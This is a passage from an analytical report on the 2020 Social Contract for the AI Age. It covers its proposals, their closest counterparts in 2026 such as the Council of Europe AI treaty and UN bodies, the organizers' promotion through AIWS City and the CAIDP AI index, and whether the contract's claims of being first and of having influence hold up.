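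Lagumdžija borrowed the IAEA's description of itself as a "central intergovernmental forum for scientific and technical cooperation", but he didn't propose inspections. When the moderator, Nanjira Sambuli, asked what powers the new agency would have and who would hold them, he named none. He replied that the agency should include everyone, governments above all, and listed the contract's power centers. One of these is AI assistants, but he instead mentioned "artificial intelligence agents like IEEE", which is an association of engineers.

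### The position in December 2026

None of the five proposals exists in the form the signatories wanted, though most have a rough counterpart.

| Proposed in 2020 | Closest counterpart in December 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention on AI | Council of Europe treaty on AI | A UN mandate, and enough ratifications to take effect |
| UN agency on AI | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Power to make or enforce rules |
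| Code of ethics for developers and users | Separate sets of principles, such as the OECD's | A single text that everyone accepts |
| Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance | Global Alliance for Digital Governance, founded by the organizers | Authority over governments |
| Supply Chain 2020 | No direct counterpart | An alliance to run it |

The treaty is the most substantial of these. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Unlike the Social Contract, it legally binds those who ratify it, and countries outside Europe can join, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including four of the founders proposed in the May draft: the United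 States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan. Germany and France take part through the EU, while India and Australia haven't signed.

To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe listed no more in November. By these records, the treaty needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. A waiting period of more than three months follows, so even if all three ratified in December, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

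The treaty's terms, set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), are milder than the signatories' plans. Governments must apply the treaty to their own use of AI, but for private companies they can either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty doesn't cover national defense, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It creates no court and sets no fines. If members disagree about the treaty, they meet to seek a "friendly settlement".

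The treaty offers more than the contract in one respect, because it requires governments to take measures to give people a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions that AI systems make or substantially shape. A person refused a welfare payment could use these protections, but someone refused a loan by a private bank might not be able to, depending on how their government chose to deal with companies.

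The treaty resembles the signatories' proposed convention, but the resemblance isn't evidence that they influenced it. A Council of Europe committee was already working on AI in September 2020. Its vice-chair, Peggy Valcke, told the organizers' conference that the committee had considered a protocol on AI and human rights. The OECD's AI principles didn't result from the contract, since 37 countries had already adopted them by then.

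UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. A year later, when he launched the Global Dialogue, Guterres called the compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). The General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to give governments shared evidence, according to United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and governments held the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither is the agency that the signatories or Lagumdžija wanted.

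Guterres has since asked for something closer to the UN route in *The Social Contract for the AI Age*. On 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments have yet to agree on a text.

The organizers' own alliance became much less ambitious, and enforcement is no longer one of its tasks. BGF and Club de Madrid founded it in September 2021 as the Global Alliance for Digital Governance, dropping the word "Democratic" from the name. According to Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance*, its tasks are to coordinate the work of governments, companies and others and to "protect fundamental values and standards" set out in the Social Contract and related documents.

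On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a newer agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, listed first among the founders in the May draft, did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

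## How was it promoted, and who took it up?

On 9 September 2020, the Michael Dukakis Institute announced the contract on its website as "the first social contract in the digital, Internet and AI era". Over the next year, the organizers promoted it through two online conferences, a virtual city, a ranking of governments and a book. Club de Madrid backed it, and a Vietnamese property developer cited it as an inspiration. None of the 30 governments in the organizers' ranking had endorsed it by that December.

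### The Policy Lab

BGF and Club de Madrid held the first conference, called a Policy Lab, on 16–18 September 2020. The pandemic had forced them to reschedule it and move it online. They wanted new ideas for a social contract on digital governance, and recommendations for strengthening the UN and other international bodies. They had already held two online roundtables, one on privacy and the technologies used against COVID-19, the other on elections during the pandemic.

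In their final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum wrote that they had "distilled the key points that the proposed document must have". But the document was already a week old, so the lab could not shape that version, only publicize it.

All ten signatories took part. Choucri moderated the session on the contract, and three of the four panelists (Vīķe-Freiberga, Cerf and Nguyen) had signed the contract. The fourth, former Finnish prime minister Esko Aho, argued that nobody can stop technology but that societies can design a model that creates trust and ensures equality. Vīķe-Freiberga welcomed the feedback that technology could bring between governments and citizens, but did not want machines to replace humans in governing.

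Several serving officials spoke in other sessions, mostly about their own institutions' plans. Manuel Muñiz, a secretary of state in Spain's foreign ministry, called for modernizing the workforce, challenging digital monopolies and taxing technology companies that work across borders. Regine Grienberger of the German foreign office described Germany's AI plans for its presidency of the EU. Yu Ping Chan of the UN presented the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and pointed out that 3.6 billion people still had no internet connection. The final report doesn't record any official committing a government to the contract.

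In the concluding remarks, Club de Madrid said it was convinced of the need to keep working with the Boston Global Forum on seven goals, the last of which was to "support and advance" the contract, along with AIWS City, the AIWS Innovation Network and a planned AI ethics index. The concluding session also included a call for the club's members and other world leaders to endorse the contract.

Club de Madrid's support was useful because former presidents and prime ministers can get current leaders to listen. It was less convincing as an independent endorsement because the club was co-hosting the event and the club's former president had signed the text. The institute later wrote in *Apply AIWS Ecosystem at AIWS City* that "organizations" had endorsed the contract, naming the club first.

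### A virtual city

On 4 September 2020, five days before the contract's launch, Nguyen set out the plan for AIWS City, an online community meant to put the contract into practice. Anyone in the world who accepted the city's rules could become a citizen. The city would follow Cerf's idea of a people-centered economy, in which "all people can create value for each other".

Nine of the ten signatories, all except Vīķe-Freiberga, sat on the city's board of leaders, according to *Introducing AIWS City and AIWS.net*. The plan didn't mention elections, although the city was based on a contract about checking power.

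Citizens were to exchange social contributions as well as ordinary goods and services, using the city's digital currency, AIWS Reward. The currency would be based on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Suppose a resident earns 20 rewards by tutoring a neighbor's child and wants to spend them on a language course. The blockchain could stop her from spending the same rewards twice, but it could not determine whether the tutoring was worth 20 rewards or make the language teacher accept them. The city therefore needed someone to set the value of contributions, enough sellers willing to take the currency, and a limit on new rewards to keep them from losing buying power. Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum reported only that the currency "has value" and is exchangeable.

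The plans had grown by 12 December, when Nguyen presented *AIWS City, the city of AI Age* (2020). He named Google and Beowulf Blockchain as technology partners. The Michael Dukakis Institute had chosen Beowulf to build the platform, but Nguyen did not specify what Google would contribute. An AIWS University would open on 9 January 2021. From 1 September, each citizen would have a Digital Home for storing and processing personal data, much like the personal data stores in Hardjono and Pentland's design for data cooperatives. Nguyen also said that an AIWS Palace was already hosting that day's event, an online conference on Beowulf's Quickom platform.

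By then the virtual city also had a partner in Novaland, a Vietnamese developer that was building a nearly $5 billion resort called NovaWorld Phan Thiet on 1,000 hectares of coast, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Novaland cooperates with Michael Dukakis Institute to add AIWS City*. The institute agreed to run leadership courses at the resort and support AI summer camps, a museum-like "History of AI house" and houses named after Cerf and Dukakis. Cerf, Pentland and Choucri praised the partnership at an online meeting in November 2020.

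Novaland's founder said the company was "inspired by the vision and standards" of the contract, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Working with AIWS City to create a new gem for the world*. This is a rare example of interest from outside politics and academia. But the company also had a commercial motive, since links to well-known people from Harvard, MIT and Google help to sell holiday homes. Its chairman, Bui Thanh Nhon, expected the partnership to "further increase the value" of the resort.

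The location was also awkward because Vietnam is a one-party state that blocks websites, while the contract promises unrestricted access to every website. The organizers had left Vietnam off their list of 35 countries for the democratic alliance. A pilot there could still have been a valuable test if residents had received some of the contract's rights, such as control over their data, but Vietnam Investment Review described plans for courses, tourism and events.

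In March 2021, BGF and UN Academic Impact held a roundtable on combining AIWS City with the resort to honor the UN's centenary in 2045 (Boston Global Forum, *UN Centennial to be marked by creation of a "Distinguished City"*, 2021). Silbersweig launched AIWS City on 9 September 2021, exactly a year after the contract. BGF opened registration two weeks later and named the contract as the city's "norms and standards", but its notice didn't mention the university, the Digital Homes or the currency (Boston Global Forum, 2021). Club de Madrid planned to hold its 2023 policy dialogue at the resort, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Local real estate project featured at global forum*.

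BGF was still promoting AIWS City in 2025, so the idea lasted at least five years. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, described it as a project combining AI, governance and finance for continuous public service. The real test of the contract would have been whether residents traded contributions or controlled their data there, and a launch and a registration date don't establish that they ever did.

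### The AI Social Contract Index

The ranking of governments was developed further. Rotenberg joined the Michael Dukakis Institute in July 2020 to set up CAIDP (Michael Dukakis Institute, 2020), and he edited the AI Social Contract Index that December. Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index* (2020) described the work as a "year-long assessment", but Rotenberg wrote in the preface that it "came together in a few months", which fits better with how new CAIDP was. The researchers were volunteers.

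The Center for AI and Digital Policy assessed the 25 largest economies and five other countries it considered influential, Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. It asked the same 12 questions about each country, on topics including human rights, public participation in AI policy, independent oversight and people's right to learn how an algorithm reached a decision about them. Each "yes" earned one point, each "partly" half a point and each "no" zero. Germany came first with 10.5 points out of 12, followed by Canada with 9.5. The United States scored 7.5 and China 5, while Kazakhstan came last with 2.5.

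The published scores contain errors. Based on CAIDP's own answers, Italy should have 9.5 points instead of 9, which would tie it with Canada. Russia should have 6 instead of 5, which would move it from the fourth of the five tiers to the third.

Question 11 asked whether the country supported the Social Contract. The answers to four of the questions, counted from CAIDP's grid, compare it with two earlier texts:

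| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Is it implementing them? | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Has it supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| Has it supported the Social Contract? | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The ten countries that scored "partly" on the contract were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan. They include six of the eight founding members the May draft proposed for the alliance. The other two, the United States and the United Kingdom, scored "no".

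CAIDP gave a "partly" to countries with policies and practices similar to those in the contract. It explained that no country could score a yes because countries had no formal way to endorse the contract. A government could therefore earn the half point by passing a good privacy law, without having heard of the document. The table is evidence that existing policies overlapped with the contract, but not that governments supported it.

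Even as a measure of overlap, the results are hard to explain. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that never endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, scored higher on this question than Estonia, the Netherlands or Sweden. Its total of 6 put it at the bottom of the middle tier. Without the half point from question 11, it would have had 5.5, the same as Indonesia in the tier below.

The institute also had a conflict of interest. It was grading governments partly on how closely they matched a document it was promoting, in a report edited by one of the document's signatories. Dukakis wrote in the foreword that the institute and its partners would seek governments' commitments to the contract and that the index "will measure our success". To CAIDP's credit, its scoring rules did not allow it to report any government as a full supporter, and it expected countries to follow "over time".

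CAIDP found that hundreds of frameworks for ethical AI existed, but that only the OECD/G20 principles had "significantly shaped the policies and practices of national governments". The OECD adopted those principles in 2019, the G20 group of large economies largely repeated them, and more than 50 governments had endorsed them. The contract was only three months old at the time, so this finding doesn't rule out later influence. CAIDP repeated the finding in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022*, published in 2023, but used the same wording and count of governments, so the repetition adds little evidence.

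### The index without the contract

CAIDP probably separated from the Michael Dukakis Institute in 2021. An April event notice in the institute's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* still placed it there, and CAIDP says it obtained tax-exempt status as a separate nonprofit on 20 December. The second edition, which CAIDP published in February 2022, now covered 50 countries. It kept only the first half of the original title, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, and dropped the half that included "Social Contract".

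The question about the contract was also gone by the sixth edition. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) lists the 12 current measures, and none concerns the contract. Question 11 is now whether a country is implementing the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Question 10, which used to be about the Universal Guidelines, is now whether the country has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

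Governments negotiated both replacements and can formally adopt them, which makes them much easier to score. That probably explains the change better than a dispute over the contract would. However, CAIDP's stated goals still include promoting the Universal Guidelines, the other older text, but don't mention the Social Contract, which its executive director signed.

The index covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages, and more than 1,400 people contributed to the 2026 edition. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are in the top tier. The United States has fallen to the third tier, which Rotenberg attributes to the Trump administration's retreat from international commitments and its repeal of earlier AI safeguards.

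### From a contract to an accord

BGF also shifted its own attention in 2021, when it began promoting an AI International Accord. It held a roundtable on the accord together with an award to Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to the United States. Earlier winners of the same award included Angel Gurría, then head of the OECD, and Cerf, according to Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award and AI International Accord Roundtable*. BGF also honored Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, at the December 2020 event where it presented the index. Such awards put the organizers in contact with people who had influence over AI policy, but accepting one didn't commit the recipients to BGF's proposals.

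The second Policy Lab, on 7–9 September 2021, was about reaching an international accord on digital rights. The contract, which a year earlier had been the agreement governments were supposed to uphold, was now background for one still to be written. It was one of several "core concepts" of the United Nations Centennial Initiative, which BGF and UN Academic Impact had started in 2019, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Global forum highlights NovaWorld Phan Thiet as Vietnam's pilot AI city* (2021). The Global Alliance for Digital Governance, founded in September 2021, likewise treated it as one of several guiding documents.

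BGF and UN Academic Impact released the book *Remaking the World: Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment* before the lab. Nguyen edited the 256-page book from papers, speeches and remarks at events that BGF had sponsored or co-sponsored. The contributors include Ban Ki-moon, a former UN secretary-general, and Ash Carter, a former US defense secretary. Since the book collects talks from many events, being included in it doesn't show that a contributor supported the contract. The UN's involvement is also easy to overrate, because UN Academic Impact works with universities and can't commit member states to anything.

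BGF still cited the contract in 2025, when Nguyen told GARP that BGF promoted ethical standards through the contract and a newer document, the Boston Finance Accord.

### Was it the first, and did it shape anything?

The institute's claim to have launched the first social contract of the digital and internet era is wrong on any ordinary reading. The World Wide Web Foundation, co-founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, published its Contract for the Web in November 2019, almost ten months earlier. That contract has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens. Under it, governments should keep the whole internet available and protect people's privacy, companies should respect personal data, and citizens should build communities that respect civil discourse. France, Germany, Google and Facebook supported it.

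Berners-Lee presented the principles in November 2018, before BGF's first scheduled discussion of a social contract in July 2019. In its planning note for that discussion, BGF complained about other people's talk of a new social contract, so the organizers knew the idea was already circulating.

The organizers may well have been the first to publish a document of this kind devoted largely to AI, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. The Contract for the Web is about the web, and it does not count AI systems as a party or propose data cooperatives or an alliance to enforce its terms. Being first in this sense would be a modest distinction, because the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines had already addressed many of the same topics under other names.

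The Michael Dukakis Institute's *How Midsize Companies Can Compete in AI* makes a vaguer claim of influence, crediting BGF with "core concepts shaping pathbreaking international initiatives". Its examples are the contract, the accord, the Global Alliance for Digital Governance, AIWS City and the wider AIWS program, which are all BGF's own. The contract did shape some of these, but that shows influence only within BGF.

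The contract came too late to have played a larger role in starting the main international efforts. The Council of Europe set up its AI committee in September 2019, and the European Commission published its plans for regulating AI in February 2020, three months before even the May draft. The contract could still have affected later negotiations, though resemblance alone wouldn't prove it. A government paper citing the contract would be much better evidence, as would a treaty containing one of its unusual ideas, such as treating AI assistants as a center of power.

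The organizers have a better case for influence through people. The Michael Dukakis Institute first hosted CAIDP, so it deserves some credit for CAIDP's later work. Rotenberg reports that CAIDP contributed to drafting the Council of Europe treaty and campaigned for countries to support it.
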